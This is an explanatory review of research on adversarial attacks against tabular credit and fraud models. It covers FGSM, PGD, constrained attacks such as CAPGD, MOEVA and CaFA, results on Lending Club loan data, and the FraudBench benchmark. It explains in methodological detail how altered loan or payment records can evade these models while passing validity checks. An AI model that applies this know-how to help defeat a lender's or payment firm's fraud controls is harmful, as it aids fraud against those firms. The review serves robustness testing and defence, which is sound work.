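# Adversarial robustness of tabular machine-learning models in financial services: what the evidence shows and what it does not

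## Credit and fraud models, and what an attack on them is

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A tabular model takes rows of a table as input, with one row for each loan application or payment and one column for each recorded fact. Banks, lenders and payment firms use these models to decide whom to lend to and which payments to stop. Some applicants and fraudsters would profit from a different decision, and they control some of the data in the row. Most methods for testing how much they can influence the decision come from image-recognition research and are only loosely suited to tabular data.

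### From a row to a decision

A lender builds a default model from past loans with known outcomes. Each row contains numbers such as income and loan amount, categories such as the purpose of the loan, and columns that the lender computes, such as the ratio of debt to income. Many models accept only numbers, so the lender turns each category into a block of 0s with a single 1 (one-hot encoding). The model gives each new row a score, often an estimate of the probability that the borrower will not repay. The lender compares the score with a threshold and approves the application, refuses it, or sends it to a person for review.

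Payment firms do much the same thing faster. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the company's fraud system, describes a model that weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. It puts the share of fraudulent payments at roughly one in 1,000. Stripe's documentation page *Transaction risk prevention* gives the risk score a range of 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. It marks those from 65 to 74 as elevated risk and lets them through, although merchants on some plans can review them by hand. A lower threshold stops more fraud but turns away more honest customers, and Stripe advises its clients to set their own by testing it on past data. An attacker only has to get a payment's score below the threshold. At the default setting, a fraudulent payment that would score 78 gets through if the attacker can lower its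 score by four points, even though it would still be marked as elevated risk.

The models behind these scores are often boosted trees. A decision tree puts a row of data through yes-or-no questions (is income below 30,000?) until it reaches an end point that holds a number. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the existing ones (*Symbolic Branch Networks*, 2025). XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used programs for this. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformers, the neural-network design behind chatbots, came second with 10%. Those figures cover every business area, so the share within credit and fraud scoring could be higher or lower.

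Boosted trees are appealing partly because they need little data preparation, and they also tend to be accurate. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) cites three studies from 2022 in which tree models beat deep learning on most tabular tasks. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attribute this to how trees handle columns of different kinds that depend on one another. The lead has shrunk, though. Simonetto and colleagues describe the five neural networks in their own benchmark as on a par with XGBoost, and in mid-2022 Stripe replaced a combination of XGBoost and a neural network with a neural network alone. Removing XGBoost without other changes would have cut recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, by 1.5%, so the engineers redesigned the network to make up the loss.

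ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, recorded a strong rise from 2023 to 2024 in AI use cases, including credit scoring and fraud detection. The Bank of England found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, so an altered row may still have to get past a person or a document check.

### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary lying

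The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on predictive models by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to an already trained model at the time of decision so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, with the training data or the model itself, for instance by corrupting the fraud labels on past transactions so that the next version of the model learns from false ones. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, makes the same distinction. The two kinds of attack call for different protections, and a model that resists altered applications may have no protection against corrupted training data.

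A second distinction, between false information and model error, matters more for credit, and the literature draws it less clearly. If an applicant who earns 30,000 reports 60,000, the model returns a low risk score that may be right for someone who earns 60,000. A perfect model would also be misled, as would a loan officer reading the same form, and the remedy is to ask for a payslip. An evasion attack in the narrow sense exploits an error in the model, using a change that moves the score a long way but leaves the real risk about the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a transaction that is still fraudulent but passes as legitimate once its amount goes from 100 euros to 101.

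Experiments often blur the two. A researcher typically takes a historical record, alters some columns by computation and keeps the original label. This doesn't show whether the outcome would have changed if the altered facts had been true. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only six explicitly considered whether a change preserves the meaning of the record. In one of the 53, Kireev and colleagues reject this requirement for tables. They argue that if the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible record, the threat is real, even if the correct label has changed. That seems right about the lender's losses, but such an attack is much weaker evidence of a defect in the model, because a test that lets the attacker double a stated income measures the lender's checks on income at least as much as its model.

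Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. A black-box attacker can query the target repeatedly and adjust the input after each response, or can build a substitute model, attack that, and then try the altered record on the target. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and justifies assuming white-box access as a way to test the worst case. It also classes adaptive attacks as white-box, because a tester designs them with knowledge of the defence and runs them against the defended model. In credit scoring, Simonetto and colleagues point out that applicants can alter some columns, but the lender computes others internally with formulas it keeps secret,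 which further limits an outside attacker.

### The formulation from image research

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest total change, on a stated scale, that the test allows. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any one feature (a column, in a table), the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, and L0 is the number of features changed. Image tests usually use a small L∞ budget, on the grounds that a picture looks the same to a person if no pixel changes much.

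Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find such a change, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each feature the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature rose slightly. It keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus. Then it moves every feature by the full ε in the direction of its sign:

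x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For a linear score, this one step is the best possible attack. Suppose a lender's risk score has weights of −0.8 for income, 1.2 for the share of existing credit limits in use, and 0.5 for the number of recent credit enquiries, with all three columns rescaled to a common range. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can change each column by at most 0.1. Raising income by 0.1 and lowering the other two columns by 0.1 each reduces the score by 0.1 × (0.8 + 1.2 + 0.5) = 0.25. An application that scored 0.2 above the refusal threshold now scores 0.05 below it, so the lender approves it. The result depends on which columns the attacker is assumed to control. If only income can change, the largest reduction is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the lender still refuses the application. Overturning the refusal would then take a budget of 0.25, compared with 0.08 when all three columns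 can change.

The same arithmetic explains why images are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the shift grows with the number of features, so many tiny changes to a high-dimensional input can add up to a large one. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels. LCLD, a credit benchmark built from public Lending Club data to predict which loans are not repaid, has 28 columns.

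When the loss function is curved, a single long step can miss the most damaging point, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves to the nearest permitted point, then computes a new gradient and repeats. Testers usually restart it from several random points and keep the most damaging result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from neural networks on images. The output of a boosted-tree model stays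 flat until some feature crosses a split and then jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow, and attacks on trees and robust training for them need other methods.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. For each small batch of examples, the trainer attacks every example against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked examples. Some versions, including that of Goodfellow and colleagues, also train on ordinary examples. On handwritten digits, their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size gave error rates of 86.2% and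 90.4%, so the benefit came from choosing changes that raise the loss. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, Mądry and colleagues' models were more than 89% accurate on digits but only 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

If the loss is small for every permitted change, then no permitted change fools the model. However, PGD only approximates the largest loss over those changes, so a small loss under PGD does not prove that the model is safe from all of them. Even an exact guarantee would not cover changes outside the permitted set, so its usefulness depends on whether that set resembles what an attacker can do.

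### Where a table differs from an image

Table columns, unlike pixels, do not share one scale. If a tester rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.1 may allow a change of 50,000 euros in income and eight years in age. Categorical columns do not allow small changes, since an applicant cannot be one tenth of the way from renting to owning. Under one-hot encoding, a switch between two nearly identical loan purposes is numerically as large as a switch from employed to unemployed.

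Columns also depend on one another. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts, so a simple validation check would reject a record in which an attack had changed only one of those figures. Researchers write such rules as formal domain constraints. An attacker cannot change some columns at all, such as the date of birth on an identity document. Researchers call these columns immutable and the rest mutable.

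It is also unclear what "imperceptible" would mean. A reviewer reads a row differently from a photograph, and may be more likely to notice a modest rise in income that clashes with the stated employment than a large one that fits. Finally, errors differ in cost. Letting a stolen card buy a 5,000-euro watch costs far more than holding up a 20-euro purchase. Attackers also pay more to fake some columns than others, and the standard formulation leaves out both kinds of cost.

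### Measuring performance, with and without an attacker

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. If 200 of 100,000 payments (0.2%) are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.8% accurate but stops no fraud. A second model that flags 160 of the 200 frauds, but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments (998), has a lower accuracy of about 99.0%.

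Researchers therefore prefer measures of ranking. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, here a fraud, above a random negative one; random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The rarity of fraud does not affect it, which makes it easy to compare across datasets but can also make a model look better than it is. The second model catches 80% of fraud and flags 1% of honest payments, which looks excellent on a ROC curve, yet only 14% of the 1,158 payments it flags are fraudulent. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 14%. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, accounts for the false alarms. Random ranking gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives in the data, which is 0.002 in this example and about 0.2 in LCLD, where Simonetto and colleagues report a class balance of 80 to 20. A PR-AUC of 0.3 would be far better than chance on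 the payments but only modestly better on the loans.

The usual measure of performance under attack is robust accuracy, the share of tested examples that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 records right and an attack overturns 20 of those. Robust accuracy is 60% if the tester counts all 100 records and 75% if the tester counts only the 80 the model first got right. A study that reports the attack's success rate instead might give 25% for the same experiment. Robust accuracy also applies only to the attack and budget tested, and adding a stronger attack to the test can lower it but never raise it. The figure doesn't mean much by itself, since a model that calls every payment fraudulent will never let an altered fraud through.

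### A small and uneven literature

NIST counted more than 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. Only a tiny part of this work deals with tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases in February and March 2025, found 853 distinct papers and kept 22. Citation trails and a further search added 31, for a total of 53 papers containing 61 attacks. Nineteen of the papers deal with cybersecurity, 24 with tabular data in general and just five with finance. The review included only papers that propose a new attack, not work devoted to defences or benchmarks, and some of the general papers test on loan or payment data, but five is still a thin base. All seven attacks in the finance papers are black-box attacks that query the model, which suits the financial setting, but only two have public code, compared with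 21 of the 61 attacks overall.

The papers vary widely in how far they respect the structure of a table. Of the 53, 44 consider in some form whether the altered record is feasible. Only 28 deal with linked columns, and 13 of those also cover immutable features and valid types and ranges. Thirty-four use the norms of image research as an attack objective. Results are hard to compare because the papers use 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one paper, and are spread across 46 publication venues.

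There is even less evidence on defence. Only 19 papers test their attack against a defence, and 15 of those test just one, nearly always some form of adversarial training. Every paper reports how often its attack succeeds, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one, on credit scoring, that measured success by the money the bank would lose. In mid-2026, Zeng and colleagues noted that researchers still validate many defences for financial AI on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions.

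## Valid attacks on loan applications

Much of the research on attacks against credit models uses loans from Lending Club, an online marketplace that connected borrowers with investors. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) turned its public loan records into an LCLD dataset. They kept only loans that the borrower had repaid in full or that Lending Club had charged off (written off as a loss). They also removed columns that could not have been filled in when the borrower applied, since those would have revealed the outcome. About 1.22 million loans remained.

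Lending Club approved every loan in the LCLD dataset, including the charged-off loans that papers often call "rejected". The model predicts which of these approved borrowers will fail to repay. A typical attack starts with a charged-off loan that the model correctly flags, then changes the application until the model predicts repayment.

### What makes a loan record valid

LCLD has four kinds of domain constraint. Immutability constraints rule out changes to the 19 features that Lending Club controls. Bounds keep each column between the lowest and highest values in the training data. One-hot encoding expands the table to 47 inputs, so there are 94 bounds. Types state whether a column holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category. Relations link two or more columns, and LCLD has ten, three linear and seven non-linear. A simple one, given in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto,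 Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), is that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

A non-linear relation ties the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term in months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the instalment has to fall to $298.93. If the amount stays at $10,000 but the term grows to 60 months, the instalment has to fall to $222.44.

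The lender's software computes the instalment, so a real applicant never enters it. The formula therefore describes which rows the software can produce. Someone who asks for 9,000 dollars gets an instalment of 298.93 dollars, whether or not that figure helps their score. A test that lets the instalment vary independently gives the attacker an option that no applicant has.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combine these rules with the perturbation budget. If Ω stands for all the constraints, the allowed changes to a record x are

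Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }.

The formulation from image research has only the first condition. Adding the second condition can only shrink the set, so constraints never make a model easier to fool for an attacker who searches perfectly. Real attacks search imperfectly, and much of what follows is about how far they fall short of a perfect search.

To let a program check Ω, the researchers write it in a small formal language. A numeric expression is a constant, a column's current or original value, or a sum, difference, product or quotient of such expressions. A constraint compares two expressions or requires a column to take one of a list of values, and constraints can be combined using "and" and "or". Because expressions can include original values, a constraint can require a column to stay the same or not to fall. The language has no "if", but "if a is above 0, then b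 is above 0" can be written as "a is at most 0, or b is above 0".

A valid record can still be unrealistic. Each feature is bounded by its minimum and maximum in the training data, so a record may combine extreme values that no single borrower ever had together, unless a constraint on how features relate forbids it. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that incomplete or badly specified constraints can let invalid records through or rule out changes that an attacker could have made.

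### How an ordinary gradient step breaks the rules

Suppose a tester rescales every column to the range 0 to 1, in data where loan amounts range from 0 to 40,000 dollars and instalments from 0 to 1,600. An FGSM step of 0.025 that lowers both columns takes the amount from 10,000 to 9,000 and the instalment from 332.14 to 292.14, but the formula requires an instalment of 298.93 for the smaller loan. FGSM changes each column according to the sign of its own gradient entry, so it does not preserve the relationship between amount and instalment. If the entry for the instalment has the opposite sign, the instalment rises to 372.14 while the loan shrinks.

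The same step can also make categorical values invalid. Suppose a loan purpose has three options, and debt consolidation is encoded as (1, 0, 0). After a step of 0.025 in each position, the block might become (0.975, 0.025, 0.025), which doesn't represent any purpose. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) list three faults that make such a block invalid: a value other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, and no 1. Their testing tool, AURORA, can repair a block by setting its largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. In this example the repair restores (1, 0, 0), so the attack doesn't change the loan purpose.

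Switching a one-hot category, such as loan purpose, changes two inputs by 1 each, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. The 2021 tests on LCLD scaled all inputs from 0 to 1 and allowed a total L2 change of 0.2. No attack could have switched a category within that limit, so the results apply only to changes in the numerical columns.

Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD in those tests against a small neural network, starting from 4,000 charged-off loans. PGD fooled the network on 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. The researchers then used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, to search for valid records near PGD's output. It found one within the budget for only 2.4% of the loans, and the network classified all of those records correctly.

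### Penalties and evolutionary search

Constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, puts the constraints into the quantity that PGD maximises. It turns each constraint into a penalty, a number that is 0 when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For an equality, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. In dollars, the record with an instalment of 292.14 has a penalty of 6.79. For the rule about accounts, the penalty is the excess, so a record with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 2. When "and" joins two constraints, CPGD adds their penalties; when "or" joins them, it takes the smaller. It then looks for the change δ that maximises

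L(θ, x + δ, y) − the sum of all penalties on x + δ,

within the budget. From there it proceeds like PGD, using the gradient of this whole expression. A separate repair handles constraints that the gradient cannot take into account.

The two parts of the expression can conflict. CPGD found valid records within the budget for 61.7% of the 4,000 loans and fooled the network on 22.0%, but it did both with the same record for only 9.85%. Increasing the number of iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised that to 10.75%.

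The 2021 paper also introduced MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate records and improves them over many generations. It starts with identical copies of the original application, because the original already satisfies every rule. In each generation, it picks pairs of parents and creates children that take some column values from each parent. It then randomly changes the children's mutable columns, within their bounds. Finally, it scores every candidate on the predicted probability of default, the distance from the original, and the total penalty, where lower is better for all three.

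MOEVA compares candidates on each of the three scores separately instead of adding the scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then the next best group, and fills any remaining places with candidates that keep the population varied. A record that fools the model but breaks a rule can therefore survive alongside a valid record that does not yet fool the model, and a later child may inherit useful values from both.

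With the same budget, MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of the same loans. It needs only the model's predicted probability, so it also works on tree models. Against a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, it succeeded on 41.5% of the LCLD loans. The lower rate may mean that the forest was harder to fool, or only that its output, which changes in jumps, gave the search less information.

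MOEVA's drawback is the number of times it has to query the model. The later tests ran it for 100 generations with 100 children in each, so it scored about 10,000 versions of every application. A researcher with a copy of the model can do that in a minute or two, but it isn't feasible for an applicant who has to submit each version to a lender.

### A better gradient attack, and the combination

By 2024, gradient attacks on valid loan records looked almost useless. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that the problem was CPGD's search method, so they designed a replacement, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), with four changes.

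The first difference between CPGD and CAPGD is how they set the step size. CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, regardless of progress. With ten iterations, the number used in the 2024 tests, the published formula makes the first step ε/10, the second ε/100, and so on. If every gradient is scaled to unit length, the whole path covers only about a ninth of the budget. CAPGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at set checkpoints. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best value found has not improved since then.

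CAPGD also uses momentum, which smooths out sudden changes of direction. Each move is a weighted average of the newly computed step (three quarters) and the previous move (one quarter). If the new step would cut the loan amount by $1,000 and the previous move cut it by $600, the amount falls by $900.

CAPGD also repairs the record at every iteration. Wherever a constraint has the form "this column equals that expression", it computes the expression and writes the result into the column. For example, when a gradient step leaves a 9,000-dollar loan with an instalment of 292.14, the repair sets the instalment to 298.93 before CAPGD computes the next gradient. The search therefore stays close to the valid records throughout, whereas the solver in the 2021 test had to search for a valid record from wherever PGD stopped.

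Finally, CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget. The original record is valid, but every small change to it may break a rule. Starting from a random point can help the search avoid this problem.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, combines CAPGD with MOEVA. It runs CAPGD on every record first, because that takes seconds. An altered record counts as a success if it satisfies all the constraints, stays within the budget and is misclassified. CAA then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. The two methods complement each other. In a comparison of CAPGD, MOEVA and another search attack across four datasets and five models, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 records and MOEVA alone on 953.

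### Results on the Lending Club loans

The 2024 study tested five neural networks designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use the attention mechanism of transformers. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. The attacks could change each application by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.

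The researchers attacked only charged-off loans that the model had correctly flagged. They left the loans it had missed unaltered and counted them as errors. If an attack produced an invalid record, they counted it as correctly classified. The 2023 paper justifies this rule by assuming that a lender's system quarantines any record that breaks a constraint and returns a refusal. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of charged-off loans that either the model or the validity check still stops.

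| Model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The same TabTransformer model flagged 69.5% of the charged-off loans both before any attack and under CPGD, but only 27.1% under CAPGD and 7.9% under the combined attack, CAA. With CAA, about 89% of the loans the model had originally caught escaped detection. A tester who had only CPGD would have reported that valid attacks affected none of the five networks, and would have been badly wrong about four of them.

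The scoring rule helps explain how this could happen, because an attack that fools the model with an invalid record gets the same score as one that never fools it. If robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, the model may have withstood the attack, or the attack may have been unable to produce valid records. Counting invalid records as successful attacks, instead of discarding them, can completely change a result.

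LowProFool, an earlier attack by Ballet and colleagues (2019), looks for the smallest weighted change that flips the decision. As *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the attack weights each column by its importance, estimated from a correlation coefficient. This pushes the changes into columns that a human reviewer would probably care less about. However, it treats every column as a continuous number and ignores relations between columns. Even with 20,000 iterations, against ten for CAPGD, it reduced the accuracy of only one network on LCLD, by 0.3 points.

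CAPGD's success depends on several components. Simonetto and colleagues removed them one at a time and attacked TabTransformer again. Robust accuracy rose from 27.1% to 44.4% without the adaptive steps, to 38.3% without the repair at each iteration, and to 38.0% when either of the two starting points was removed. The repair made a difference only on LCLD, and removing it changed almost nothing on the phishing and hospital datasets in the same study. That fits the instalment example, since a formula that fixes one column exactly is hard to satisfy by following penalties alone.

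The combined attack, CAA, also misses some successful changes. STG still flagged 53.6% of the charged-off loans under CAA, and a slower search method called BF* lowered that to 53.0%. The problem is clearer when the budget changes. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered STG's robust accuracy under CAA to 38.5%, but at a budget of 5.0 it was 48.9%. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the true robustness cannot have risen. CAA searched the larger space less well. TabTransformer's measured robust accuracy also rose, from 2.2% at a budget of 1.0 to 7.1% at 5.0.

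Robust accuracy also depends on how long the attack searches, so a high figure at one search length does not show that a model will withstand a longer search. On a dataset of network traffic, RLN kept a robust accuracy of 94.0% under CAA with the standard 100 generations of MOEVA. Doubling the number of generations reduced it to below 40%, and 1,000 generations reduced it to zero.

The test is limited evidence about lenders. It included no boosted trees, although MOEVA could attack them, and it assumed the attacker had full access to the model. The researchers kept the original label on every altered record, although a borrower who asks for 9,000 dollars instead of 10,000 may really be a lower risk.

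### Does imperceptibility mean anything for a table?

In image research, the perturbation budget is a proxy for what a person can see. A loan officer usually sees only the submitted application, with no original to compare it with. The officer can judge whether the application looks plausible and whether the documents support it, but not how far it is from a version the applicant never sent. The exceptions are repeat customers and people who revise an application after a refusal.

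The usual budgets also allow changes that are large in everyday terms. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who changes nothing else could add nearly 500,000 dollars to a stated income if the highest income in the training data is 1 million. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is the most established measure, and noted that nobody had checked any proposed definition of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement.

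He and colleagues tried to define the idea more precisely with four measures. Proximity is the distance between the original and the altered record, and sparsity is the number of columns that changed. Sensitivity divides each change by the column's standard deviation, so a change counts for more in a column that normally varies little. Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns. Lowering the loan amount while raising the instalment is a small change by ordinary distance but a large one by this measure, because the two normally rise and fall together. An altered record counts as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a statistical threshold.

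Researchers ran five attacks from image research against four models on 11 datasets, none of which were about credit. The dataset closest to a loan application is Adult, a set of records about people in which 99 of the 105 inputs come from one-hot encoding. On Adult, FGSM, PGD and an attack closely related to PGD produced outliers for all or nearly all records against all four models. The other two attacks, which minimise L2 distance, produced outliers for 14% to 46% of records. One of these, the Carlini and Wagner attack, was often little better than random noise at fooling the models, so some of its apparent subtlety comes from barely changing the records.

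Those outlier rates depend partly on the settings. The first three attacks had a budget of 0.3 per column, so they could move every number by up to 30% of its range at once, and records altered that much would probably look odd. The results for categories are more informative. Against neural networks, PGD altered about half of the one-hot columns, while the other attacks left them almost untouched. He and colleagues used the attacks in their standard form, without domain constraints, so PGD's changes, spread over that many columns, would leave most categories invalid.

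Of the four measures, deviation best approximates what a reviewer or an automatic anomaly check could notice, because it reflects how columns normally vary together. Proximity and sparsity better reflect how much the attacker has to alter. It is reasonable to limit those alterations, but they take effort and money, so a budget in dollars would express the limit better than a distance.

### Attacks since 2024

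Later work has mostly tried to satisfy the constraints more efficiently. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) replaces CPGD's fixed sum of penalties with an augmented Lagrangian, which gives each constraint its own weight and increases that weight for as long as the record violates the constraint. The attack, CAPx, treats misclassification as another constraint and searches for the smallest L2 change that satisfies them all.

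On LCLD, with an L2 budget of 0.4 and 300 iterations, CAPx succeeded on 45.2% of cases, MOEVA on 19.4% and PGD on none. When CAPx and MOEVA both had 625 iterations and MOEVA had a population ten times larger, MOEVA reached 69.4% and CAPx 56.6%, although each MOEVA iteration took about six times as long. CAPx is the better attack when computing time is short. In 2021, MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of cases with half the L2 budget, but against a different network and with different search settings. Success rates from separate papers are therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

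Nishad and colleagues also looked for a universal change, a single fixed change that works on many applications. This would be worrying in lending because one person could discover it and sell it to others. After training on 400 LCLD cases, the best change worked on only 2.9% of 3,000 new ones, compared with 75.4% on traffic from medical devices. But the lending test apparently started from loans that the network had rightly approved and tried to get them refused, which is the opposite of what an applicant would want. The network refused only about 2.5% of all loans and caught about 7% of the charged-off ones, so most approved loans were probably far from the threshold. The 2.9% is therefore weak evidence on whether a universal change could turn refusals into approvals.

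*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model for the repair. Such a model learns what real records look like by learning to remove noise from corrupted data in small steps. The method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps, which push the record towards a wrong classification, and a few denoising steps, which pull it back towards realistic data. After each denoising step, it also moves the record slightly in the direction that most reduces the rule violations.

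On a version of LCLD with six relations, CARDIFF left an average violation of 1.8, measured as the sum of the squared errors, compared with 14.3 for CPGD, 29.9 for PGD and 157.8 for CAPGD. CAPGD's figure is surprising because that attack has a built-in repair. Robust accuracy was 39.8% under CARDIFF, 51.4% under CPGD, 46.6% under PGD and 30.8% under CAPGD. None of the average violations is zero, and plain PGD appears to lower accuracy substantially, which suggests that these accuracies count invalid records as successful attacks. They cannot be compared with the 2024 figures. CARDIFF needs constraints with a usable gradient, so it cannot directly enforce if-then rules or categories.

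In AURORA, Silva and colleagues weight altered records by their distance from the original. A record within a set distance counts in full, and the weight falls to a tenth at twice that distance. As they describe the rule, invalid categories add to the measured distance only when the record is already beyond the limit, so a record with an invalid category would still count in full if it stayed close to the original. Their test used a boosted-tree model on network intrusion data, not loan data.

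All these attacks need a list of constraints, and for LCLD researchers wrote the relations by hand. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts constraints from the data instead. It uses denial constraints, which state that certain conditions cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, a constraint might state that if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan cannot have the smaller instalment. The mining program tolerates a few exceptions so that occasional errors in the data do not hide a genuine constraint. CaFA then alters a record with a version of PGD that treats each column according to its type and limits both the number of columns changed and the size of the changes. Finally, a solver moves the record to a nearby point that satisfies the mined constraints.

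A solver had failed in the 2021 test on LCLD. Ben-Tov and colleagues later reached a success rate of 87.6% with a gradient attack under an older type of mined constraint, where previous attacks had reached at most 60%. Researchers who had used these constraints earlier had concluded from low success rates that such constraints make models more robust, but the rates were low because the attack was weak, as with CPGD.

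Other researchers now use these attacks as standard tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies CaFA to a different family of models, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAA to large pretrained ones. Mined rules could save a lender from writing constraints by hand, but how strict they are depends on the data. If the data contained a 10,000-dollar loan with an instalment of 332.14 dollars, the example rule above would reject an instalment of 350 dollars on a 9,000-dollar loan with the same terms, but accept one of 310 dollars, which the formula also rules out.

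## FraudBench and how the test procedure changes the result

Tests of loan models have differed in how they treat altered records that break a domain constraint, and their results have differed accordingly. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark covering loans and card payments, measured how much this choice matters. For each dataset, it kept the model, attack and perturbation budget the same and changed only how the test enforced domain constraints and which columns the attacker could reach. On LCLD, these changes moved the number of valid successful attacks from about four to more than 2,800.

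### Data, models and the main attack

FraudBench's version of LCLD has 1.34 million loans and 63 columns, more than the 2021 version, and 20% of the loans ended in default. The other three datasets contain payments. FraudBench's version of IEEE-CIS has 392 columns. Sparkov has 11 columns and 1.3 million simulated card payments, of which 0.6% are fraudulent. CCFD has 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. Most of CCFD's columns are anonymised mixtures of the original ones with no business meaning, so nobody can write domain constraints for them. CCFD is therefore a useful control, since discarding invalid records should not change the results there, and it did not.

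To save computing time, FraudBench uses 10% of each dataset and sets aside a fifth of that for testing. Most tests were run with three random seeds and the results averaged, which is why the counts below have decimals. The CCFD scores are weak evidence because the test set contains only about ten frauds and the results vary widely between seeds. Before any attack, the neural network's PR-AUC on CCFD was 0.683, with a standard deviation of 0.189 between seeds.

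FraudBench tests three kinds of model: a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the network. The main attack is CAPGD with ten steps. Zeng and colleagues rescaled each numerical column to a standard deviation of 1 and set an L∞ budget of 0.1, so the attacker can change every number by up to a tenth of its column's standard deviation. If stated incomes have a standard deviation of 60,000 dollars, the attacker can change each one by up to 6,000 dollars.

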